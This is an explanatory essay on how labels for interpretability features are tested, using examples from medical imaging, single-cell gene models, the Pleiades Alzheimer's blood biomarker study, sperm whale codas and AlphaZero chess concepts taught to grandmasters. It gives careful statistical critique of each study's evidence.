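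The exposure attribute may reflect which patients get which kind of X-ray. Hospitals often use portable machines at the bedside for people too ill to stand, and the exposure of those images varies more. This explanation is plausible but hard to assess, because the paper describes the change as overexposure in some places and underexposure in others.

Even altered images did not settle how networks predict sex from images of the retina. The attribute involved the choroid, a layer of vessels behind the retina, and its direction was the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. The panel suspected that the men and women in the dataset also differed in other ways, perhaps in short-sightedness or pigmentation.

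Another weakness of altered images is that changing one internal number in the generator may alter both something visible and something too faint to see, and the panel can describe only the visible part. If thicker eyeliner came with a slight change in skin colour, for example, the classifier might be responding to the skin colour. Researchers could check this by drawing eyeliner on the original photographs with ordinary image software and running the classifier again.

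### Whether doctors can learn to see it

If a description captures a real cue, people should be able to use it on new images. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tested this with cues to a person's sex in retinal photographs. They trained a network on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes, then inspected heatmaps and images altered so that the network rated them more male or more female. The images altered towards male had thicker vessels and a sharper optic disc. From these impressions they wrote 14 hypotheses, such as "the optic disc is larger in males".

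They then measured the features in photographs that were not used in training. Nine hypotheses went forward after a first test on 100 images, and five of those held up in a second test on 400. In male eyes, the network of retinal vessels was longer, with more branches and junctions, and vessels covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

The first test had greatly exaggerated the differences. The difference in the number of branches was 1.07 standard deviations in the first set of images but 0.27 in the second. The five findings also overlap, since a longer vessel network will usually have more branches and junctions. Two of them were barely significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.045 and 0.048. The 500 images came from 367 patients, so some probably showed both eyes of the same person, which can make such p-values too low.

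Next, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images looked at 100 pairs of photographs and tried to pick the male eye in each. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. After the training, they took the test again without feedback.

| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
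| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Guessing gives 50%, so neither group could do the task at first, but both improved clearly. Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Specialists may be no better than other careful observers at spotting a cue that no one has been taught, though they are still needed to say what it might mean.

These scores can be compared with an AUROC, which is also the chance of ranking a random male eye above a random female one. The network that supplied the hypotheses scored 0.66 on one set of test images and 0.73 on another, so the trained observers came close to it. They scored far below the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues' network achieved with over 500 times as many training images, and most of what that network detects is still unexplained.

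It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the five features. The strongest, the number of junctions, differed by 0.30 standard deviations between male and female eyes. If the measurements follow bell curves, someone who used this feature perfectly would pick the male eye only 58% of the time. Adding the darkness around the optic disc would raise this to about 61% if the two features were independent. People may therefore have learned other cues from the practice pairs. A group that received the same feedback without the descriptions would have shown how much the descriptions helped.

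Diseased eyes may contain further cues to sex. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that networks trained on images of eyes damaged by diabetes predicted sex at least as well as earlier networks with similarly small training sets.

### Designing a panel

These studies suggest that a panel judging SAE features should not know which label the researchers favour, or whether a given image shows the feature strengthened or weakened. The panel should also not know which items are real features, as in Adams and colleagues' ratings of protein features.

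Blinding was useful even in Lang and colleagues' less formal process. When the medical experts first saw the pale ring around the cornea, they did not know which way it moved the prediction. They reasoned that the ring is more common in older people, whose blood sugar tends to be higher, so a thicker ring should raise the prediction. But a thicker ring lowered the prediction. If the experts had known the direction beforehand, they might never have exposed this mistake.

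Some of the items should be decoys, such as image changes that are just as visible but leave the feature's activation unchanged. Finding convincing explanations for nine of ten real features is impressive if the panel finds them for only one of ten decoys, but not if it finds them for eight. The second outcome is a realistic danger, since annotators have seen patterns in random directions in BERT.

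Panel members should write down their answers before discussing them or seeing anyone else's. In Lang and colleagues' study, the clinicians wrote notes first and the social scientists then worked with those notes in front of them. The notes helped the social scientists understand the anatomy, but also meant that their agreement with the clinicians was not independent. Two of the models' developers were also on the panel. A compromise would be to give everyone a neutral guide to the anatomy, collect separate answers, and only then share notes.

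Researchers can then measure how far the separate answers agree. The percentage of matching answers can be misleading, because two people who nearly always give the same answer will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

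Suppose two ophthalmologists each judge whether 100 altered images show a change in the blood vessels. Each says yes to 90 images, and they agree on 84. By chance they would both say yes to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and both say no to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82)/0.18, or only 0.11. If each had said yes to 50 images and they still agreed on 84, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.68. Agreement is 84% in both cases, but only the second gives much reason to think the judges are responding to the same thing in the images.

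Kappa requires judges to choose their answers from a fixed list, such as "known", "possibly new", "confounded" and "cannot tell". Without the last option, unsure judges would have to guess, and their guesses would look like opinions. With more than two judges, researchers can calculate kappa for each pair and report the average and the range.

After agreeing on a description, the panel can also look at new pairs of unaltered images and predict which image in each pair activates the feature more strongly. This tests the description directly, and guessing would score 50% on average.

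### When experts agree on a wrong story

A high kappa shows only that specialists agree. They may still be wrong, because people who trained with the same textbooks can make the same mistake independently. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives two well-known examples from medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because it seemed obvious that removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Doctors gave some patients drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, but the drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats.

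Panels are especially vulnerable to after-the-fact explanations because a knowledgeable group can often explain a result in either direction. Collarbones tend to appear higher in X-rays from portable machines, and Black patients in the United States are in hospital more often, so Lang and colleagues' panel expected higher collarbones to raise the prediction of Black race. When higher collarbones lowered it, the panel noted that, in this dataset, portable-style images were more common among White patients (76%) than Black patients (69%). This explanation may well be right, but the panel reached it only after seeing the result, and the researchers did not test it by training separate classifiers for the two types of image.

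The panel's account of the ring around the cornea has the same weakness. Once its members knew the direction, they proposed that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this. The explanation is therefore better than an untested one, although the researchers chose the check after they had the explanation in mind.

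An explanation can also identify a real cue but misjudge its importance. The panel thought that the bones might look more conspicuous because they were denser, which could result from nutrition, environment or other causes that the data did not record. Changing how the bones looked did shift the classifier's prediction. But Gichoya and colleagues' networks predicted race almost as well after the researchers hid differences in bone brightness, so a network does not need this cue. Removing it would probably not stop a classifier from predicting race.

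## Testing a label against new data from the world

Using a label to predict a result that the people who wrote it have not seen is a harder test than explaining a known result, because a panel can explain almost any result once it has seen it. Matching a label to a database is not a test of this kind, because researchers usually find the label by searching the database. An experiment can also show what happens to one gene when another stops working, which a record that the two are active together cannot show.

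Data count as new if nobody used them to train the model, train the SAE or choose the label, even if they are not recent.

### Gene databases and random directions

Cells make RNA copies of the genes they are using, and laboratories can count these copies in a single cell. Geneformer is a model trained on these counts from about 30 million cells. It receives each cell as a list of genes, ordered by how active each gene is compared with its usual level.

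Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on all 18 layers of Geneformer, using 2,000 cells from K562, a laboratory line of leukaemia cells. The SAEs produced 82,525 working features. To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and looked for known groups of genes that were over-represented among them. For example, if a database lists 100 of 10,000 genes as taking part in cell division, 20 random genes would include 0.2 of them on average, so a set with five would be a clear match. Of the Geneformer features, 52% matched at least one group across five databases. In scGPT, another single-cell model, 31% did.

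These shares mean little without a negative control. Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) published one in November, in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*. They trained SAEs on scGPT and on models of their own, then repeated the matching with random directions, which matched groups in two of the databases at least as often as the SAE features did. Fewer than 5% of the SAE features reappeared in a second training run.

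The reason is probably similar to the one for BERT's random directions. If a model places genes that appear in most cells near one another, almost any direction will pick out a set of them, and many of these genes belong to the same well-documented groups. Zhang and colleagues did not run this control on Geneformer, and their SAEs were smaller than Kendiukhov's, so the 52% might still exceed what random directions would give. Until someone runs the control, the 52% is weak evidence that any particular label is right.

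### Removing a labelled feature

Kendiukhov also tested whether Geneformer uses its features in the way their labels suggest. The test covered 50 features with many database matches, all in one layer, and 200 cells for each. It removed one feature at a time and compared the change in Geneformer's output scores for the genes in the feature's labelled group with the change for all other genes:

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{|\text{mean change for labelled genes}|}{|\text{mean change for other genes}|}$$

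The median was 2.36. Thirty of the 50 features scored above 2, and six scored above 10.

Even a poor label could score fairly well on this test, because removing a feature directly changes the activations only at the genes where it was active, and the labels came from the genes where it was most active. A fair control would remove a random direction with the same activity on the same genes.

The formula can also give a misleadingly high score. If removing a feature raised half of the other genes by 0.2 and lowered half by 0.2, their mean change would be zero and the ratio would be enormous, even though every gene had been affected. The highest score, 114.5, came from a feature whose labelled genes changed by only 0.208 on average, while the others changed by 0.002. Removing a feature for cell-division machinery changed its labelled genes 13 times as much, but that feature scored 7.6 because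 the removal also affected other genes.

In scGPT the median was 0.98, and none of the 50 features scored above 2. Kendiukhov suggests this was because the real expression values had been lost and the test gave every gene the same value. That may be part of the explanation, but when Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave scGPT the same value for every detected gene, cell types could still be identified from its activations almost as well as before.

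### Silencing 48 transcription factors

A transcription factor is a protein that raises or lowers the activity of other genes. If Geneformer represents this control, silencing a transcription factor in real cells should change the features that represent the genes it controls. An earlier laboratory project had silenced about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in K562 cells. It used CRISPR interference, which blocks a cell from copying a chosen gene into RNA.

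Kendiukhov tested 100 of the silenced genes, including 48 transcription factors whose targets are listed in the TRRUST database. For each gene, Kendiukhov fed Geneformer 20 cells in which that gene was silenced and looked for features whose activation differed clearly from that in untreated cells. For each transcription factor, the test then measured whether the top genes of those features included more of the factor's known targets than chance would predict.

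Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, but it changed a feature associated with the factor's own targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which.

An earlier companion study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested Geneformer's attention, which determines how much the model draws on one gene when processing another. Attention predicted the effects of silencing no better than a simple correlation between the two genes' expression levels did.

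The three successes may be luck. If each transcription factor had a 5% chance of passing by accident, 2.4 of the 48 would pass on average. Repeating the test with each transcription factor assigned another's list of targets would measure the chance rate.

The 45 failures are also hard to interpret, because the test might have missed regulation that Geneformer does represent. TRRUST lists only a fraction of the true targets, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and some of those it lists may not respond in leukaemia cells. Twenty cells is a small sample for such noisy measurements. A positive control would check, without using Geneformer, whether the known targets were overrepresented among the genes whose measured expression changed. If they were for only three or four transcription factors, no feature could have done much better.

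The 92% needs a control too, since any two groups of cells differ somewhat. Comparing 20 untreated cells with other untreated cells would show how many features change when no gene has been silenced. Cells often differ in sequencing depth, the number of RNA copies the laboratory counted in each cell. In the models that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves, three numbers per cell, led by depth, explained much of the models' predictions about hidden genes. In scGPT, cell type mattered more than depth. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* also found technical signals among the features of scGPT and a similar model, and many features for cell types did not carry over fully from one study to another.

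### A second set of SAEs

The low score may have been due to training the SAE only on K562, a single type of cell in which many transcription factors might not be active. Kendiukhov therefore trained new SAEs for four of Geneformer's layers, using an equal mix of data from K562 and from immune, kidney and lung cells. Five of the 48 transcription factors passed in the best layer, and four, one and none passed in the others.

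None of the five transcription factors was among the original three. Two random selections of these sizes would share 0.3 on average, so the lack of overlap is what chance would produce. Five successes would also not be very surprising by chance. If each transcription factor had a 5% chance of passing, five or more would pass about 9% of the time in a single layer, and choosing the best of four layers raises that probability.

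Kendiukhov argues that the small improvement shows that Geneformer itself is the bottleneck. That goes too far, because the control changed only the cells used to train the SAEs. The new test used the same silenced cells, incomplete list of targets and SAE design, any of which could have kept the score low. Training a probe on all of a layer's activations would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe could predict which genes respond to the silencing of transcription factors left out of its training, the information would be in Geneformer and the SAE would have missed it.

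### From linked features to linked genes

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a larger test, based on the links between features. Removing a feature in one layer and measuring the features in later layers showed which features affect which. In Geneformer, 53% of the links between labelled features connected features that shared a database term. One link ran from a DNA repair feature to a DNA damage response feature, which makes biological sense.

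Kendiukhov considers 53% far above chance because the databases contain thousands of terms. But the starting features were the 30 with the richest labels in each of four layers, and this pair shared 113 terms. Features with so many labels could easily share one with an unrelated feature. Shuffling the labels among the later features would show how often that happens.

The map also makes predictions about genes. If one feature affects another, silencing the first feature's top genes should change the second's. Kendiukhov compared 282,250 such pairs with the silencing experiments, and the predictions were barely better than guesses:

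- The direction of the change was right for 56.4% of the pairs.
- The correlation between predicted and measured strength was 0.038.
- For 36 of 599 silenced genes, the predicted targets included unusually many of the genes that responded. The cutoff was p < 0.05, so chance alone would produce about 30.

The 56.4% agreement in sign may be no better than chance. Most of the links had the same sign, and if 80% of the predictions and 60% of the measured changes were decreases, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56% of pairs, even if they were unrelated. The correlation of 0.038 is too weak to be useful for predicting what silencing a gene will do. Its p-value was below 10⁻⁹² because there were so many pairs.

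A feature can correctly match a label in a database even if a prediction based on that label fails. Genes for DNA repair tend to be active together, so a feature that tracks them deserves the label "DNA repair genes". But the label is not evidence that changing one of those genes will change the others.

### Features without labels

The first map started only from labelled features. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traced all 4,065 features in one layer that were active often enough to test. Eight of the 20 features with the most links had no database label. In a blog post about the project, *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models*, Kendiukhov warns that the most important features are disproportionately unlabelled.

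The figures do not support this, because about 46% of all the traced features had no label, compared with 40% of the 20 most connected. But a study of only labelled features would still miss eight of those 20, so the advice to include unlabelled features is sound.

The same study strengthened features that are more active in mature immune cells. In Geneformer's last layer, all three such features moved the model's output for immature cells towards the pattern of mature ones. The shifts were tiny, at most 0.0025 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They also concern only Geneformer's output, so a laboratory would have to change the activity of the corresponding genes in living cells to learn whether the features identify what makes a cell mature.

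### From nine features to the length of DNA fragments

Researchers working with Geneformer took labels from a database and tested them in new data. A study of Alzheimer's disease instead used features to decide what to measure in patients.

When cells die, fragments of their DNA enter the blood. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a model with seven billion weights, to process these fragments along with their methylation, chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. Prima Mente trained the model on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, as described in *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*. It then trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations to detect Alzheimer's from a blood sample, using samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. The people with and without Alzheimer's were similar in age and sex.

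The interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on Pleiades' last layer to find out what this classifier relies on. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes using gradient attribution, which estimates how much the output would change if a feature became slightly stronger or weaker. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

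Fragment length has a plausible biological meaning. Cells wind their DNA around protein spools, and when a cell dies, enzymes tend to cut the DNA between spools. A piece from one spool is typically 167 base pairs (DNA letters) long, with 147 wound around the spool and the rest in a short connecting stretch. A change in how cells pack or break down their DNA could therefore change the length of the fragments.

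Goodfire also found that Pleiades arranges fragments by length along a U-shaped curve, and suggests that the model represents lengths near 147 and 167 with special precision. The evidence for this is harder to assess because the article describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

### A simple classifier and 25 new people

The nine features suggested that fragment lengths alone should help to identify people with Alzheimer's, a hypothesis that researchers could test without Pleiades. Goodfire calculated seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements for only 81 people, enough for many patterns to appear by chance.

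To reduce that risk, the researchers drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept only the measurements that their selection method chose in at least 90 of them. Eleven survived. A logistic regression then combined the 11 into a probability:

$$P(\text{Alzheimer's})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_{11}x_{11})}}$$

Each $x$ is a measurement, and training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. A person can inspect all 11 weights, but not the seven billion in Pleiades.

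The important test used 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA. They differed from the first group in age, how they were diagnosed and how their samples were processed. Goodfire measured success by AUROC, the share of all possible pairs of a patient and a healthy person in which the patient gets the higher score. If 12 of the 25 had the disease, there would be 156 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the patient scored higher in about 122 of them.

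| Measurements used | Tested on | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 25 new people | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 25 new people | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 25 new people | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 25 new people | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| All three | 25 new people | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |
| Final classifier | Parkinson's dataset | 0.51 | 0.41–0.62 |

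The fragment length result is encouraging because the lower end of its interval is above 0.5, but the interval is wide enough to include both a nearly useless test and an excellent one. A database match could not have provided this evidence, since earlier research had not linked fragment length to Alzheimer's.

Whether length beats methylation is also uncertain. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the difference of 0.23 would have an interval from about −0.09 to 0.55. Both scores come from the same 25 people, so comparing them person by person might narrow the interval.

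The classifier does not show what Pleiades relies on, because fragment length could separate patients from healthy people even if Pleiades did not use it. The evidence about Pleiades still comes from the nine features. A more direct test than gradient attribution would be to remove those features and measure how much worse Prima Mente's classifier performs on new patients.

### What a confounder could still explain

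Fragment length may predict Alzheimer's because of the disease, or because of something else that differs between the patients and the other participants. Suppose a clinic processes the patients' blood later than the other participants' blood. White blood cells burst in samples that stand too long, and their DNA adds long fragments. A classifier could then identify the patients by detecting the delay. Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability cannot distinguish disease biology from the effects of how researchers collected the data.

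Parts of the study's design make such explanations less likely. Matching the first group by age and sex reduces the influence of both. A quirk of one clinic could help in the second study only if it also occurred there. The researchers ranked each measurement across the regions within each person, so a change that lengthened all fragments equally would have no effect. However, DNA from burst white blood cells might change some regions more than others, and ranking would not remove that difference. Medication and other illnesses are also possible explanations.

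The classifier's score on Parkinson's disease was 0.51, which suggests that it does not detect brain disease in general. The developers of Pleiades report that the model can detect Parkinson's with a separate classifier for that disease, so the blood samples probably contain some signal. But the score of 0.51 does not rule out a confounder, because a difference in how the Alzheimer's studies handled blood might not occur in a Parkinson's study.

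Testing more people would give a more precise estimate of the effect. With 250 people, half of them patients, an AUROC of 0.78 would have a confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.84. Goodfire said in January that validation in larger groups was under way, and the trade magazine GEN reported that Prima Mente was following people over time with both blood samples and brain tissue. But a larger sample alone would not remove a confounder. Researchers would also need to process patients' and volunteers' samples together, record how long each one stood, and check that the classifier still works on samples handled the same way.

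### Sperm whales and the tone of clicks

Researchers can also use a model to find properties to measure when nobody knows which ones matter. Sperm whales exchange codas, short series of clicks that biologists have traditionally classified by click count and timing. In *Approaching an Unknown Communication System by Latent Space Exploration and Causal Inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) trained a generator to turn lists of numbers into imitation codas. They trained a second network to recover some of those numbers from the sound, which led the generator to give those numbers audible effects.

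The researchers then set individual numbers to extreme values and measured how the sound changed. This affected the number of clicks and how regularly they were timed. Biologists already considered both important, so this result served as a positive control. The average frequency of the sound also changed, which suggested that the tone of the clicks might matter too.

In *Vowels and Diphthongs in Sperm Whales*, Beguš and colleagues looked for such differences in real recordings. They reported two recurring types of coda that differ in their strong frequency bands, and others in which the bands rise or fall. These findings make it unlikely that the property was just an artifact of the generator.

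It is less clear that the whales use the difference in tone to communicate. The frequencies in a recorded click depend partly on the whale's body and on the angle between the whale and the microphone. Beguš and colleagues argue that the whales control the difference, but even if they do, the sounds need not work like vowels, which distinguish one word from another. Playing whales two codas with the same timing but different tones would test whether they respond to the difference. Both studies used recordings of whales near Dominica, so recordings from another ocean would be a more independent check on the two types.

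### Taking a feature into the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test a feature's label where the label disagrees with the database or goes beyond it. One of Simon and Zou's protein features suggested unrecorded sites where certain bacterial enzymes may bind a sugar compound. A laboratory could replace the amino acids at one of these sites and measure how well the enzyme still binds the compound. As a control, it could replace equally conserved amino acids elsewhere in the same enzyme. If only the first change weakened binding, the feature would have located a binding site missing from the database.

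The prophage label for a feature in the DNA model Evo 2 can be tested in a similar way. Many prophages cut themselves out of a bacterium's DNA and multiply when the drug mitomycin C damages that DNA. A researcher could choose unlabelled stretches of DNA where the feature is active and equally long stretches where it is not, treat the bacteria with the drug, and count the copies of each stretch. An increase only in the first group would be strong evidence that the feature is active on working prophages. If neither group increased, the label might still be right, because many prophages have lost the ability to cut themselves out.

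## Teaching people a concept they did not have

A laboratory experiment can test a label only if someone has written one. When a model has a concept for which people have no word, researchers can instead show people examples and see whether they can apply the concept to new cases. Chess suits this method because programs play far better than any person and can supply the answers.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its activations and human chess concepts. The researchers also looked for patterns in the activations without starting from known concepts, and most of the patterns they found in the later layers remained unexplained.

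In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched those later layers for concepts that people lack, then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters. In one of their positions, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king, and most players would press on by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 so it can regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

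### Contrasting chosen and rejected lines

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses both to explore possible continuations, called lines. The search produces one preferred line and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues reasoned that a concept that motivates a plan should be more strongly present along the preferred line than along the rejected ones.

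They represent a concept as a concept vector $\mathbf{v}$, which has one entry for each number in a layer's activations $\mathbf{z}$. The product $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}$ measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find $\mathbf{v}$, they solve

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\ \lVert \mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+}\ \ge\ \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

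where $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ holds the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ those $t$ moves into a rejected one. Keeping the sum of the absolute entries small leaves most of them at zero. Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also add constraints from rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred one.

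A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so a useful solution also needs a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the gap is 1 and the layer has three neurons. After one move, the activations are (3, 1, 2) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 1) in the rejected one, a difference of (2, 0, 1). After two moves, they are (4, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2), a difference of (2, 1, −1). The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives a gap of exactly 1 both times, and its entries sum to 0.5. A vector that ignored the first neuron would need entries of at least 2 and 1 to reach that gap, for a sum of at least 3, so the method picks the first neuron.

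Finding such a vector proves very little, because some vector will almost always fit. The layers that Schut and colleagues used have 16,384 neurons, and a line of a dozen moves imposes far fewer constraints. The researchers therefore looked for other positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes and use them as teaching examples.

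Prototypes can still share a property other than the intended concept. AlphaZero chooses lines with a better predicted result, so a vector that encodes only that prediction would separate chosen from rejected lines in almost any position. Concept vectors are known to encode properties that occur alongside a concept. Schut's (2025) doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, shows this with artificial images of coloured shapes. As red and triangles occurred together more often, their concept vectors became more similar, and red appeared to matter more to a network's recognition of striped triangles.

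### Strengthening known concepts

The researchers checked the method on concepts that already have names, using chess puzzles with known themes. They found a vector for each theme and strengthened it in AlphaZero's activations. The 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues), reports that AlphaZero then solved more of the puzzles.

Damaging a network rarely makes it play better, so this result suggests that the vectors capture something AlphaZero can use when choosing a move. It does not show that each vector captures its own theme, because a general "this is going well" direction might help with every kind of puzzle. Strengthening the vector for one theme while AlphaZero solves puzzles on another would distinguish the two explanations. The test also used known concepts, so it supports the method more than it supports any of the new concepts.

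### Where human concepts fade

Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and human games spanned 7,857. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544, while two layers in between showed almost no difference. The positions were about equally varied before they entered the network, with raw inputs spanning 728 directions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games.

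The extra directions might hold concepts that are missing from human play. But AlphaZero trained only on its own games, so it may just represent familiar kinds of position in finer detail.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) also points to the later layers, in another chess model, a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. The study used probes, including sparse concept vectors like those above, to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre. Their accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18; guessing would give roughly 50%.

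Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". The decline is clear, but a more ordinary explanation is that the network's last layers may discard a concept once it has influenced the choice of move. A probe that fails to find a human concept also does not show what is there instead. The most flexible of the three probes did worst, scoring 57–67% where concept vectors scored 77–86%, so some low scores probably reflect too few training examples.

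The researchers also tested whether probes trained on ordinary chess worked on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Accuracy fell by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the probe. They interpreted the drop as a sign that the network memorises patterns instead of grasping principles. Since most of the accuracy remained, the result seems equally consistent with a network that has the concepts but applies them less reliably to unfamiliar boards.

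### Can a student network learn it?

Many of the vectors that Schut and colleagues found apply to only one position or encode nothing useful. To remove these, they tested whether each concept's prototypes could teach the concept to a student network, which was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they used the latest version whose first choice of move matched the finished AlphaZero's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so the student could play chess but did not yet know the concept.

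They divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, then trained the student to copy AlphaZero's move probabilities by minimising

$$\sum_{x\in X_{\text{train}}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{AlphaZero}}(x),\ \pi_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the list of probabilities a network gives to the possible moves in position $x$. The penalty is zero when the two lists are identical. Finally, they counted how often the student and AlphaZero chose the same move in the test positions.

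Copying a stronger player should help a student whatever positions it trains on, so for comparison the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less. In the published examples, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes taught the student as much about the concept's positions as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training would have.

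However, students trained on a concept's prototypes also outperformed students trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions. Part of their advantage therefore comes from prototypes being good chess lessons in general. The evidence that they learned the specific concept is their further improvement on that concept's own positions. A sharper test would compare them with students trained on the prototypes of a different concept.

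This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the 20% rule for choosing the student, so it is not the share of concepts that students tried and failed to learn.

### Do human games already contain it?

A concept that a network can learn may be one that every chess player already knows. To guard against this, the researchers searched positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, aiming to find concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training. They also gave each concept a novelty score, which compares how well human games and AlphaZero's games can account for the concept's vector.

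For each collection of games, they calculated a set of directions at right angles to one another that summarises the activations. They then rebuilt the concept vector as closely as possible from the first $k$ directions of each set:

$$\text{novelty}=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

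For example, if 100 directions from human games leave an error of 0.40 and 100 from AlphaZero's games leave 0.35, the score is 0.05. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested. Using the same $k$ for both sets matters because AlphaZero's games span more directions and would otherwise have an advantage.

The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the student test. Of every 1,000 original concepts, about 24 would pass the student test, and 17 or 18 would also pass the novelty filter.

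A positive score is weaker evidence of novelty than it sounds. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so those games should account for them slightly better even if the concepts were familiar. Finding vectors the same way in grandmasters' games would show how large this advantage is. The score also measures what people play, and a grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it as too risky.

### Four world champions

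The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, with no overlap between players, for a total of 13. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept, choosing a move and explaining their thinking. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together.

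| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept at first, then two of four after the lesson. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first. Black drives it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6. That pawn weakens the shelter around Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

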